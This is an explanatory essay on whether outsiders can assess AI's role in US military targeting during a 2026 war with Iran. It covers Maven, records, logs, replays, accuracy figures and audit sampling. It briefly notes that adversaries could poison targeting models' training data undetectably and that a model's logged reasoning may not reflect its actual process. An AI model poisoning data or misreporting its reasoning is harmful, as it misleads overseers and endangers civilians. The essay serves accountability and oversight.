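# Can outsiders assess the role of AI in military targeting?

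## What does AI do in choosing targets, and what would an assessment have to show?

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces decide what to attack, in what order and by what means. It begins long before anyone fires a weapon and continues after impact, when staff judge whether the attack worked. Over the past decade, AI software has entered almost every part of this process. Attacks are still approved by people in the chain of command, the line of authority that runs from the political leadership through commanders to those who carry out a strike. Whether anyone outside that chain can find out what the software contributed became a public dispute after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces used AI to strike their targets, which numbered more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours according to the Department of War's *Hegseth Says 'Epic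 Fury' Goals in Iran Are 'Laser-Focused'* (2026). On the first day of the war, a missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran.

Soldiers use the term kill chain for the steps from finding a possible target to striking it and judging the result. How long these steps take depends on the target. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a paper for Britain's Royal United Services Institute, separates deliberate targets, which planners identify and locate days or weeks ahead, from dynamic ones, which turn up during operations or within about 24 hours of the attack and get much less preparation.

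### Maven and the kill chain

The US military's main targeting and intelligence platform is Maven Smart System. Much of what the public knows about it comes from *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme to bring AI to the armed forces. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, took over. The name "Maven" now refers to both the programme, which produces image-recognition models among other things, and Maven Smart System, the platform that Palantir builds. The platform puts the models' output on one map together with the other data a targeting staff needs.

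The Maven Smart System grew from about 20,000 users in May 2025 to more than 100,000 by September 2026, as Harper reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). NATO uses it, and Poland has now signed a contract for it, according to Adamowski in *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (2026).

Possible targets used to be hard to find because there were too many images for analysts to examine. An executive of the satellite firm Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to examine a single day of the company's imagery. Computer-vision models, which learn to recognise objects from large collections of images, now search the imagery first, and a likely target appears in a yellow box on the Maven user's screen. Ukraine has a comparable tool, Avengers. It identifies 70 percent of enemy equipment in real time, according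 to *What is the kill chain*, by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence.

Someone then has to identify the object. A truck may carry rockets or vegetables, so staff look for a second source, such as an intercepted signal or a radar image. US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, fed its Maven platform from 179 data sources in 2024. The software combines these on one map, whereas analysts once had to carry printouts between terminals. Analysts confirm or reject the label that the model proposed. Signals alone are often not enough because, as Tollast and colleagues point out, an enemy can fake radio and radar emissions.

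A confirmed object becomes a target only when staff build a case for it in a target record, the file that holds the intelligence, imagery, legal review, estimate of civilian harm and approvals. Large language models help with this work. They answer questions in plain English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and analyze uploaded documents, and such models can also draft the text of a file. Anthropic's Claude filled this role in Maven when the war began, although the Pentagon was already cutting ties with the company because it had refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The military kept using Claude while it waited for a replacement, according to The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). By June, Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, was in use in the system, as Gungor reported in *Pentagon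 reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war* (2026). Software can also rank the targets. In *US uses AI to identify targets in preparation for operation against Iran*, TASS relayed an account from The Washington Post's sources, who described a platform that identified hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by priority.

Lawyers and specialist staff review the case by checking the site against a no-strike list, applying the rules of engagement and estimating how many civilians the attack may kill or injure. Someone with the authority to accept that risk must then do so. Software can compare the site with the list and do the calculations for the casualty estimate. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) includes calculating the likely effects of a particular weapon among the software's uses. The commander still has to judge whether the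 military gain justifies the expected harm.

Who approves a strike depends on the target. Commanders delegate many decisions, while ministers keep some of the most sensitive for themselves. The approver may see a different ranking from the list of target priorities. Maven Smart System also ranks the aircraft and missiles that could reach a chosen target, by time to strike, distance and fuel. A statement that AI "gave commanders options" could refer to either ranking, so it leaves unclear whether AI helped decide what to hit or only how to hit it.

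The user can order the strike from the same screen and then watch the result on video. According to the Post, AI tools also help evaluate strikes afterwards. Staff use these evaluations to confirm or revise the analysis that put the target on the list. If software and staff both misread a strike as a success, any mistake in that analysis goes uncorrected into the next round of targeting.

Several models may therefore have handled a target before a commander sees it. In the AI Now Institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at a policy research group, describes the kill chain as a series of different algorithms, each with its own flaws and each feeding the next. If three models in a row are each right 95 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 86 percent of the time. People between the steps can catch errors, but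 there are now fewer people to do so. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the platform to match the performance of the main targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with roughly 20 staff instead of more than 2,000. CSIS holds that the software speeds up decisions without loss of analytical rigour. That may be true, but comparing the cells' output does not establish it. A smaller cell also leaves fewer people who can later describe what they saw.

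### Decision support is not an autonomous weapon

Maven Smart System is a decision-support system, meaning software that gathers data and suggests or ranks options but leaves the formal decision to a person. An autonomous weapon, once somebody has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, compares how the two can go wrong. A false identification by an autonomous weapon can kill at once, while one by a decision-support system does harm only if a person acts on it.

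Decision support is in one respect harder to assess than an autonomous weapon, because some of the evidence lies in what a person noticed, understood and believed, which no machine records. Much of the evidence about an autonomous weapon is in the machine. Blanchard and Bruun concede that the distinction between the two is less clear in practice. An operator with a few seconds and no other source of information may do little more than pass on the machine's output. Nadibaidze and colleagues object to the word "support" because it presumes that the software strengthens human judgement, which is one of the things an assessment ought to test.

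US policy covers weapons in more detail than advisory software. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define "appropriate". The law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limit on where in the kill chain they may use AI, as Lyngaas explains in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*.

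### "Humans make decisions"

American officials consistently say that humans make the targeting decisions. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2026, adding that AI was not making lethal ones. In a video covered by DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands Central Command, said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. His spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, told Manson (2026), for *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*, that AI does the initial screening of incoming data and generates "points of interest", which human analysts verify. He said the tools do not make targeting decisions.

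Even if all of this is true, it leaves open how much the AI shaped the choice. For example, software might scan 10,000 vehicles and flag 50, from which analysts keep ten and a commander approves eight. A human would have made every lethal decision, but the software would have excluded 9,950 vehicles from human review and marked the other 50 as suspicious before anyone had assessed them.

An approval also does not show what the approver did. An officer who spends an hour on the imagery and asks for another drone pass leaves the same entry in the file as one who glances at the screen and agrees. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports testimony that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, gave to a congressional human rights commission in September. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control,"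 she said, arguing that the person at the end of the chain often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation.

Automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it, makes this worse. Blanchard and Bruun warn that it can turn the human into a "passive approver". It is also hard to see from the outside, because a 99 percent approval rate could mean either that the system is excellent or that the officers have stopped checking.

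AI can also improve human judgement. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the same commission that it can help verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery. He also pointed out that the software works within rules set by people, such as the level of civilian harm commanders have decided to tolerate. An assessor who looked only for machine error would miss these human decisions.

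### One target every 86 seconds

A total of 1,000 targets in 24 hours comes to about one every 86 seconds. That is the average rate of strikes, and it doesn't show how long each target was under review, because many targets could have been under review at once. If 100 teams worked in parallel and completed 1,000 reviews a day among them, each review could last almost two and a half hours.

Much of the review also took place before the war. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the opening salvos hit "hundreds of preplanned targets" after "months, and in some cases, years" of planning against them.

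This answers the simplest version of the worry but raises a subtler one, that a file staff completed years ago may describe a building whose use has since changed. The school in Minab, for example, had once stood inside the perimeter of a neighbouring naval compound. For a preplanned target, the date of the last real check matters more than the number of hours spent on the file.

Pace is more informative for dynamic targets, because they don't have years of preparation behind them. General Michael Kurilla, Cooper's predecessor, said that Central Command had built a system able to "dynamically prosecute" over 1,000 targets every 24 hours. The campaign as a whole ran slower. The U.S. Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives more than 11,000 targets in the first 29 days, or roughly 380 a day. These totals don't separate prepared targets from newly found ones, but the share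 of newly found targets presumably rose as the prepared list ran down, and a slower day late in the campaign may have left less time per target than the first day did.

They do not isolate the contribution of AI either. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, declared under oath that Maven "enabled" strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours. He made the statement in a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power an xAI data centre, in which the government argued that the military could not do without the company's computing. The statement is good evidence that forces used Maven on a large scale, but it does not show what the software did for any particular target.

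### Four questions

"Was AI responsible?" is too blunt a question to investigate. It contains at least four, and they need different evidence:

1. Did anyone use AI on this target, and at which step?
2. Did its output change the decision?
3. Did a person check that output effectively?
4. Was the system reliable enough for lawful use?

Outsiders sometimes cannot establish whether AI was used in a strike at all. In February 2024 US airstrikes in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Weeks later a senior US official boasted that AI had helped to identify the targets of those strikes, but Central Command subsequently said it "did not know", according to The Independent's *'We want to use it for everything'* (2026). An outsider cannot tell whether the command kept no record linking AI output to individual strikes or preferred not to look. Confirmation that AI was used is also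 becoming less informative as Maven Smart System grows. When most of a headquarters works on one platform, nearly every strike will have passed through it, so a useful answer has to specify whether the strike involved an image detector, a language model or just the map.

Assessing AI's influence on a strike means asking what would have happened without it. The answer is unusually clear for one strike in 2019. During the raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were on their way home from work at an olive press. Without the detection, the attack very probably would not have happened. The software's role became public only in 2026, through Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, as Shabibi (2026)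 recounts in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the casualty-monitoring group Airwars. Most cases will be less clear. If analysts had watched a site for years and software then moved it up a list, the AI may have changed only the timing of the strike. It may also have reassured someone who would otherwise have hesitated.

The third question, whether a person checked, depends on the conditions that Mysyshyn described. A reviewer needs time to look and the authority to say no. The reviewer also needs information that did not come from the same software, because comparing a label with a summary that another model wrote from that label is a weak check.

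A single strike can't show how reliable a targeting system is. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, obliges forces to distinguish civilians from military targets and to verify what they attack. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs, told Lyngaas that an investigation would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output within it. Answering that requires the relevant error rates. The 70 percent figure for Ukraine's Avengers measures how much enemy equipment the tool finds. It doesn't measure how often the tool labels a civilian vehicle as military, which is the rate that matters for civilians. Even a low error rate matters at scale. If one target in a hundred is wrong, striking 1,000 targets a day means ten wrong strikes daily. Feldstein asked the commission how far, if at all, the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of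 its thousands of strikes. Past performance also may not carry over to a new place. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, testified that small changes in a statistical system's inputs can produce very different results.

A reliable system, careful human review and a good outcome do not always occur together. A commander may check nothing that a reliable system produces, and a careful reviewer may approve a disastrous strike because every source shared the same outdated fact. Whether a strike succeeds or kills a civilian, the result alone does not prove whether the AI failed or whether anybody checked its output.

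Assessment therefore takes two forms. An investigation examines one event to establish what happened and who was responsible. It can show whether staff used AI on a target, whether the output influenced them and how they checked it. It can hardly establish reliability, because one failure is compatible with an error rate of one in ten or one in ten thousand. Establishing reliability requires an audit, a systematic check of many decisions, or of a system, against a stated standard. The standard is a problem here, because an auditor can measure how long reviewers took but cannot pass or fail the result against "appropriate levels of human judgment" until someone decides what level is appropriate.

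### How far from command?

An outside assessor is anyone who examines a strike or a targeting system without answering to the commanders responsible for it. This excludes investigations that commanders order into their own forces. Such an investigation can be honest and thorough, and its officers may see classified material that nobody else will. But they report to a commander who has a stake in the result and can narrow their questions. In March 2026, Central Command was looking into reports of civilian harm from a campaign it was directing. After the 2019 attack in Syria, the US military rejected Barakat's claim. The Pentagon opened a second review after the broadcaster NPR investigated the case, but never released the results.

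Outside assessors vary in how close they are to military command. The closest work inside the defence ministry but have some independence from its leadership. In the United States the main example is the inspector general, whose independence is based in law, and offices that test equipment can play a similar role. Legislatures, courts, and auditors who report to a legislature, such as the US Government Accountability Office, are further removed because they belong to other branches of the state. International investigators, journalists and casualty monitors like Airwars work outside the state. They are independent of the commander, but they generally have no right to see classified files.

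The companies that supply the AI are hard to place on this scale. A Marine Corps message describes Maven Smart System as government-owned and contractor-operated, according to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*. Palantir is thus outside the chain of command but closer to the software than any inspector. It also holds a Pentagon contract with a ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion, which gives it little reason to volunteer what it knows. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch told the September hearing that information about military AI has often come from investigative reporters and whistleblowers rather than governments.

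## What records and system access would an assessor need?

An assessor would need different sources to establish whether AI was used on a target, how much it influenced the decision, how people checked its output, and how reliable the system is. The table lists six kinds of access an outside assessor might have and what each can establish.

| Access | Use of AI on this target | Influence on the decision | Human check | Reliability of the system |
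|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public evidence only (footage, satellite images, witnesses, leaks, official statements) | Sometimes, if an official or a leak confirms it | Rarely | Rarely, and only from people who were there | Individual failures, but no error rate |
| Official statistics and policies | For a campaign, not for one target | No | What the rules required, not what staff did | Only if the military publishes error rates and its method |
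| Target records | Often, if staff marked which material came from AI | In part: the evidence behind the case | In part: approvals, objections, second sources | Only across many records, with a separate account of what each target was |
| System logs | Yes, for the steps the software recorded | In part: whether the AI output came before or after staff chose the target | In part: what users opened and for how long | In part: how often users rejected outputs, not who was right |
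| Replay of the system | Nothing beyond the logs | Yes for the software's recommendation, no for the person's decision | No | In part, if the assessor repeats it on many cases with known answers |
| Model weights, training data and settings | No | No | No | In part: the model's weak points, not its error rate in use |

Each row is a separate kind of access, and having one does not imply having those above it. For example, a company might hold a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its output, without ever having seen a target record. An investigation of one strike relies mostly on target records and system logs.

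### Public evidence, statistics and policies

Craters and satellite images can show what a weapon hit, but they look the same whether software or a person picked the target. Outsiders therefore learn about the AI from officials and leaks, and the officials may not know themselves. In the al-Rawi case, a US military spokesperson told Airwars (2026) that there was "no way of knowing" about specific strikes. Kraus (2026) writes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, that Project Maven has been exempt from reporters' freedom of information requests for years.

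Without better access, outsiders can reach opposite conclusions about the same strike. In April, *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) called it "increasingly certain" that Claude, operating within Maven, had identified the Minab school as a target. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people instead. A log of what Claude received and produced for that target, if one exists, would do much to settle the dispute.

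Official statistics are useful for judging scale, but they can be incomplete. Britain once gave Airwars a list that was supposed to include the date and location of every strike by its air force that had killed militants. The list omitted a strike in Syria that killed three fighters and a civilian, although the government had described that strike to parliament. An assessor with only the list would not have known about the omission.

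Policies are limited in a different way, because they describe only what staff should do. Before the Iran campaign, US Central Command reviewed its targets, and staff could also start an optional vetting process. The Decoder reported that it remains unclear whether anyone did so for the school. The policy shows that staff had the option, but an assessor could learn whether they used it only from the target record or the people involved.

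### Target records and system logs

A target record should show the case for the strike and the date of each image, and it may identify which material came from AI. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which supplies Maven's image-recognition models, uses AI so routinely that it created a standard disclosure for its AI-generated products, according to The Independent. If those labels remain when staff copy material into a target record, an assessor could trace some of the AI's contribution without access to the software, though the labels wouldn't show whether anyone relied on it.

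System logs are better evidence of how people behaved. Suppose a log records that an image arrived at 09:14:02 and that version 12 of a detection model labelled a building "military storage" three seconds later. An analyst opened the image at 09:16:40 and clicked "accept" at 09:16:49. This tells the assessor which model handled the target and that the analyst accepted the label nine seconds after opening the image. The analyst might have been careless, or might have spent the previous hour studying the same building on another terminal. Similar timings across hundreds of targets would be stronger evidence of carelessness. Kraus relays an officer's description of agreeing with Maven's conclusions in quick succession ("Accept. Accept. Accept."), and an assessor could use timestamps to find out how common that was.

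The order of log entries can also help show whether the AI influenced a decision. If analysts nominated a building on Monday and the model first flagged it on Tuesday, the AI did not originate the target, though it may have made the analysts more confident in their choice. The log has to preserve what the software displayed as well as what it computed, because users are less likely to see a warning in a second tab than one in the middle of the screen.

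Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reports that Pentagon users went through 20 billion tokens (words or parts of words that a language model reads or writes) a day during the 38-day air war. If that rate held throughout, it comes to about 58 million tokens for each of the campaign's 13,000 strikes. Much of that traffic presumably had nothing to do with individual targets, so an assessor would need each log entry to carry an identifier that links it to a target record. Without those identifiers, the military could hold complete logs and still have "no way of knowing" whether it used AI on a particular strike.

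The records may also belong to several organisations. When the war began, the NGA produced the image models, while the Pentagon's chief AI office paid for the platform's licences and managed its text functions. CSIS reports that a memo of 9 March ordered that office to take over the whole platform. An assessor looking at the first day's strikes would probably have to request records from the NGA, the chief AI office and Palantir.

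Supporters of military AI told RTÉ that these systems hold large amounts of data that the military can record and potentially audit, which should make decisions easier to account for than when they depended on paper and conversation. That benefit depends on someone choosing to keep the data, or on a law that requires it. Küsters and Conradie use the phrase "human beyond the loop" for a targeting system whose actions nobody can reconstruct or audit afterwards. One of their examples is a language model whose reasoning nobody logs and no reviewer can interpret.

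Logging a model's written reasoning would help, although that reasoning may not describe what produced the answer. The inputs, the outputs and the user's actions are firmer evidence. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) want engineers to build in auditability from the design stage. Upgrading the logging later cannot recover data the system never stored.

### What access to the model adds

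Researchers who audit commercial AI often want access to the weights because it lets them test a model in ways its public interface doesn't allow. Weights are valuable for judging a targeting model's reliability but nearly useless for explaining a single strike. They don't record who ran the model, which image they gave it, what they asked, or what they did with the answer. The same weights can also produce a correct label in one headquarters and a wrong one in another if the two supply different data.

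In the Minab case, the US military missed a note identifying the building as a school, according to The Decoder. If that was the decisive failure, someone with the target record might find it quickly, but even an expert could study every model in Maven without finding it.

The weights, training data and settings do help an assessor find out how a model is likely to fail. With the weights, an assessor can run the model on thousands of test images and look for the conditions in which it makes mistakes. The training data may explain those mistakes. Training a single Maven algorithm could take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book, and if hardly any of them contain snow, that could explain poor results in winter. Küsters and Conradie warn that an enemy could also tamper with the training data to bias a model towards certain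 targets, in ways that nobody would detect while using it.

An assessor would need to know the system's settings, which usually get too little attention. A detection model typically gives each object a confidence score, and someone sets the threshold that score must reach before a box appears on the screen. A lower threshold finds more real targets but also produces more false ones, so the same model can perform very differently depending on a number its developer may not have chosen.

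### How a replay works

A replay means running the same version of a system on the data it had at the time, to see what it would have recommended. Its main value is that the assessor can then change one thing and run the system again. Take a building that software placed high on a priority list, and suppose the assessor suspects that an outdated database entry was the reason. The procedure would be:

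1. Recover everything the system had received by the time of the decision, including images, intercepts, database entries and the no-strike list. Any corrections that staff made later have to come out.
2. Restore the same version of every component. For Maven that means the image models, the language model and the ranking software. It also means any tools that staff built themselves, since CSIS describes a feature called Maven Logic that lets users create functions powered by language models without writing code.
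3. Restore the settings and prompts: the confidence thresholds, the priorities in the ranking, the standing instructions to the language model, the user's questions and the documents the user uploaded.
4. Run the system with nothing changed and compare the result with the log. If they don't match, the assessor has not rebuilt the system, and the later steps could mislead.
5. Correct the database entry, leave everything else alone and run the system again.
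6. Compare the two results. The building may have dropped off the list, moved down it or stayed where it was.

If the building drops off the list when the assessor removes the old entry, the recommendation depended on that entry. If the building stays, the entry may have been irrelevant, or a faulty image detection may have been enough to put the building on the list by itself. When two inputs are each sufficient, removing only one changes nothing, so the assessor also has to try removing both.

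Semafor suggests that a deeper look at satellite imagery, or an internet search, could have prevented the Minab strike. An assessor could add a recent image of the site to the system's inputs and check whether it flagged a problem with the target. If it did, the fault lay in the data people had given it. If it still recommended the building, the software had a fault of its own, whatever its role in the strike.

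Maven's developers have done something similar on a small scale. American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to see him. *Point, click, destroy* reports that the team later ran Maven on the same video and it detected the man in less than a second. The test was easy to run because it needed only one video and one model, and everybody already knew the shepherd was there. It also worked in the other direction, by adding AI to a decision that people had made without it. The result is reasonable evidence that the software could have helped, but one video isn't enough to estimate how often it would miss a shepherd or detect one who wasn't there.

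Replaying a whole kill chain is harder than replaying a single step, because a slight change in an early label may disappear or grow in later steps. If the logs include the intermediate outputs, the assessor can rerun one step at a time and find where the recommendation changed.

### When the data or the model have gone

An assessor can't run a replay if the data has been deleted. When Maven's developers wanted to train a model to hunt submarines, they discovered that the hard drives on the US Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft were wiped after every mission. The navy had no need for the recordings once the aircraft landed, and presumably nobody was trying to hide anything, but an assessor would still have no data to replay.

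If the original imagery is unavailable, archived commercial images might replace some of it, but they would come from a different camera at a different hour. Replaying the software with these images would test how it would have processed similar data, which is useful but weaker evidence about the actual strike. If a replay is impossible, an assessor can still use a log of the screen display to establish what the analyst saw, but not what the system would have recommended with correct input.

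Models disappear as well, because they are retrained or replaced. Early in the Ukraine war, the Americans had algorithms retrained overnight, Manson says in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast (Bateman and Manson, 2026). A strike on Tuesday might then have involved a different model from one on Monday, so "Maven" would be too vague a description of what to rerun. Kraus recounts that after Google left, another company maintained its algorithms until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and the work stopped. The language model in Maven changed during 2026, so replaying a strike from March with the model in use that autumn would test a different system from the one used in March.

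Even with everything preserved, a language model may respond differently to the same prompt, because it usually chooses each word partly at random. Turning off this randomness reduces the variation but does not always eliminate it, because the hardware may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next. The assessor therefore has to run each version many times and compare how often each one gives each answer.

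Suppose the original version puts the building on the priority list in 90 of 100 runs, and the version with the corrected database entry does so in 20. The entry clearly affected whether the building was listed. If the counts are instead 55 and 50, chance could easily explain the gap, because the margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points. Reducing that margin to five points would take nearly 800 runs of each version.

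### Why a replay stops at the screen

No procedure of this kind recreates the human decision. The officer who approved the strike now knows the outcome and cannot review the file without that knowledge. The officer may also have known things that were never entered in the system, such as what a colleague said on the phone. Logs show little about fatigue or pressure from superiors, and people's memories tend to change to fit the explanations they have since had to give.

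An assessor could show the same file to other officers, giving half of them the AI's recommendation and withholding it from the rest. If 18 out of 20 approve the strike with the recommendation and only nine out of 20 without it, the recommendation probably sways officers like them. This is good evidence about the system but circumstantial evidence about the strike, since the officer who approved it might have done so without the recommendation. Early interviews would help more, as would a rule that approvers write down their main reason at the time.

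### Testing the people together with the software

The experiment with the 40 officers tests how people respond to the software, which a replay leaves out. Shoker and Dorsey (2026) argue in *Testing the Limits* that evaluators should have been testing this all along, by assessing the model together with its data and interface, the operators, the command structure and the speed at which outputs become decisions. AI companies mostly test their models in static, controlled settings, and the tests used to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell do not cover the law of war or military decision support. A model that does well in such a test may do badly when a tired analyst has to review thousands of its outputs.

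Some arithmetic with Maven's reported figures supports them. According to Bloomberg's reporting, which the Kyiv Independent summarised, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent. For simplicity, this calculation assumes that their mistakes are independent. If analysts search the whole image themselves and also check Maven's detections, both miss a tank 6.4 percent of the time (16 percent of 40 percent), so together they find nearly 94 percent. If the analysts look only where Maven has drawn a box, they find about 50 percent (84 percent of 60 percent), which is worse than they would do without the software. The model and the analysts are the same in both cases, so testing either alone would not reveal the difference.

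Time pressure could matter just as much. GZERO Media (2026) reports that language models raised Maven's capacity from around 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, and that Manson thinks the ability to cross-check is eroding. An Israeli intelligence source described spending 20 seconds on each target proposed by Lavender, a system used in Gaza to identify suspected militants. An assessor could measure the effect of time pressure by planting known errors in an exercise and varying how long reviewers have. One group might get 20 seconds per file, another two minutes and a third 20 minutes, and the assessor would count how many errors each group caught.

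*AI for Military Decision Making* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends formal qualifications for operators involved in lethal operations and regular certification for units that use AI systems. It also recommends that units share performance data with the experts who test the software. If they did, an outside auditor would have an existing record to examine.

Testing the whole arrangement is slow and expensive, and a result from one headquarters may not apply to another with different staff. People who know they are in a test also tend to be more careful. Assaad and Dorsey accept that simulations cannot fully reproduce a battlefield. They also point out that a system's purpose can change, as when operators began using Maven, originally a tool for analysing video, for targeting. A test of the first use provides little evidence about the second. Testing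 the model alone costs less and anyone with access can repeat it, so it remains a sensible way to find obvious faults early, but it can't establish that the arrangement as a whole is reliable.

The Pentagon recently told Congress that an AI assistant had cut the time needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97 percent in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey object that nobody has independently verified the figure and that faster validation is not necessarily accurate. If a check that took 100 minutes now takes three, an assessor would need to know whether it still identifies as many schools.

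### Maven's published accuracy figures

The public figures for Maven's accuracy are mostly old, and they vary widely:

- In December 2017, Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reported on a trial with drone video in the Middle East. The software identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time a few days into the trial and about 80 percent of the time just over a week into it, following several updates.
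- Manson's account of the early deployment in Somalia is less flattering. There, the detections were wrong more than half the time.
- Models that succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan managed 30 percent in the Philippines, where people stood against green jungle instead of dusty ground.
- The comparison of about 60 percent for Maven with 84 percent for soldiers dates from 2024, as does a figure of 30 percent for Maven in snow, according to the Brennan Center. The Independent, also citing Bloomberg, attaches a figure of under 30 percent to desert terrain where the weather can change the landscape abruptly.

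None of these past figures should be taken as Maven's accuracy today. The jump from 60 to 80 percent within days suggests that a figure can go out of date quickly, and the fall to 30 percent suggests that it is of little use outside the place where it was measured. Most of the figures also leave out false alarms. *Point, click, destroy* reports that long after Maven's deployment in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed.

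Suppose an area of 100 square kilometres contains 20 tanks. At a 60 percent success rate, Maven would detect 12 of them. At ten false detections per square kilometre, it would also mark 1,000 things that were not targets, so only about one in 84 of its detections would be a tank. The two rates come from different tests, and the real ratio may have been much better. Still, "60 percent accurate" doesn't show how many false detections analysts may have to reject.

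Newer official statements omit numbers of this kind. The NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists among the agency's achievements improving its models to "meet or exceed" human performance in detection, classification and tracking, but gives no error rates. When The Cipher Brief asked Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, about its progress with AI, he said the best measure of a year was how quickly the models ran, and that delays had fallen by 80 percent. But he also stressed that the work had to be correct and that he wanted several sources for each identification. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the Iran war, according to *AI at war*, Pigman's (2026) report for the news agency AFP. Nobody appears to have published an accuracy figure from the campaign.

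The models may well be far better than they were in 2024, because computer vision has improved and the military has gathered a great deal of new data. Officials have chosen to publish speed and volume, but outsiders cannot use these measures to confirm whether the models have improved.

### How many strikes would an auditor have to check?

An auditor with access to target records could produce the missing figure by drawing a random sample and finding out how many targets were wrong. For a simple random sample from a long list, the number of records needed is roughly

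n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

where p is the expected error rate, m is the acceptable margin and 1.96 is the value that corresponds to 95 percent confidence. If the auditor expects about 10 percent of the targets to be wrong and wants to be within three percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.0009, or 385 records. The length of the list matters surprisingly little. For all 13,000 strikes in the Iran campaign, the number falls only to about 375.

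A small team can manage that, but it yields only an average. An auditor who wants separate rates for cities and open country, or for prepared and newly found targets, needs a sample of about that size for each. Each model version also needs its own sample. If developers retrained the software halfway through the campaign, the overall rate combines results from two systems and may not be accurate for either.

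Rare errors are harder to detect. If one target in 100 were wrong, an auditor who checked a random sample of 300 records would still find no errors about 5 percent of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). A clean sample of that size can therefore rule out an error rate much above 1 percent, but not 1 percent itself, which would mean 130 wrong targets over 13,000 strikes.

Suppose exactly one target in a list of 1,000 is wrong. A random sample of 300 records has a 30 percent chance of including it. For a 95 percent chance, the auditor needs 950 records, so it is simpler to read them all. If ten targets are wrong, a sample of about 260 gives a 95 percent chance of catching at least one, but the auditor would probably miss most of the others.

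Auditors can find more errors by checking the targets most likely to be wrong. Warning signs might include old imagery, a school or clinic nearby, a single source of intelligence, or an approval that took seconds. Minab would have shown at least one of these signs, since the school stood beside a naval compound. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 targets show such signs, and the auditor reviews all 50 and finds five that are wrong.

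The auditor found those five by reading the riskiest files, so they don't show that 10 percent of the whole list is wrong. To estimate how many of the other 950 targets are wrong, the auditor also needs to check a random sample of them. If a sample of 300 contains no wrong targets, the whole list contains at least five and, with 95 percent confidence, no more than 12. Reading only the risky files would have left 950 targets unexamined, and a purely random sample of the same total size would probably have caught only one or two of the five.

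This arithmetic applies only if the auditor draws the sample. If the military picks the files, handing over more of them doesn't fix the problem. The auditor also needs the complete list of targets, with imagery dates and locations, before choosing any of them, because a missing entry, like the one in the British strike data, can't be selected.

### What was the target really?

Measuring an error rate requires a reliable record of what each target was. In a laboratory test, people create this record by labelling the images beforehand. After a strike, the building may be rubble and the people who knew its purpose may be dead or have fled. The military's assessment often draws on the same intelligence that put the target on the list, so it can repeat the original mistake. If three strikes in every 100 hit the wrong target and reviewers identify only one of them, the measured error rate is 1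 percent instead of 3. A larger sample would make the auditor more confident in that figure without correcting it.

Militaries and outside monitors can differ widely on such facts. Airwars has tracked at least 8,198 civilian deaths caused by the US-led coalition against Islamic State, while the coalition has admitted to 1,437 casualties. These are counts of harm, not of mistaken targets, since a strike on a real military target can also kill civilians. But an auditor who used the coalition's count to decide which strikes had gone wrong would start with less than a fifth of the deaths Airwars has tracked.

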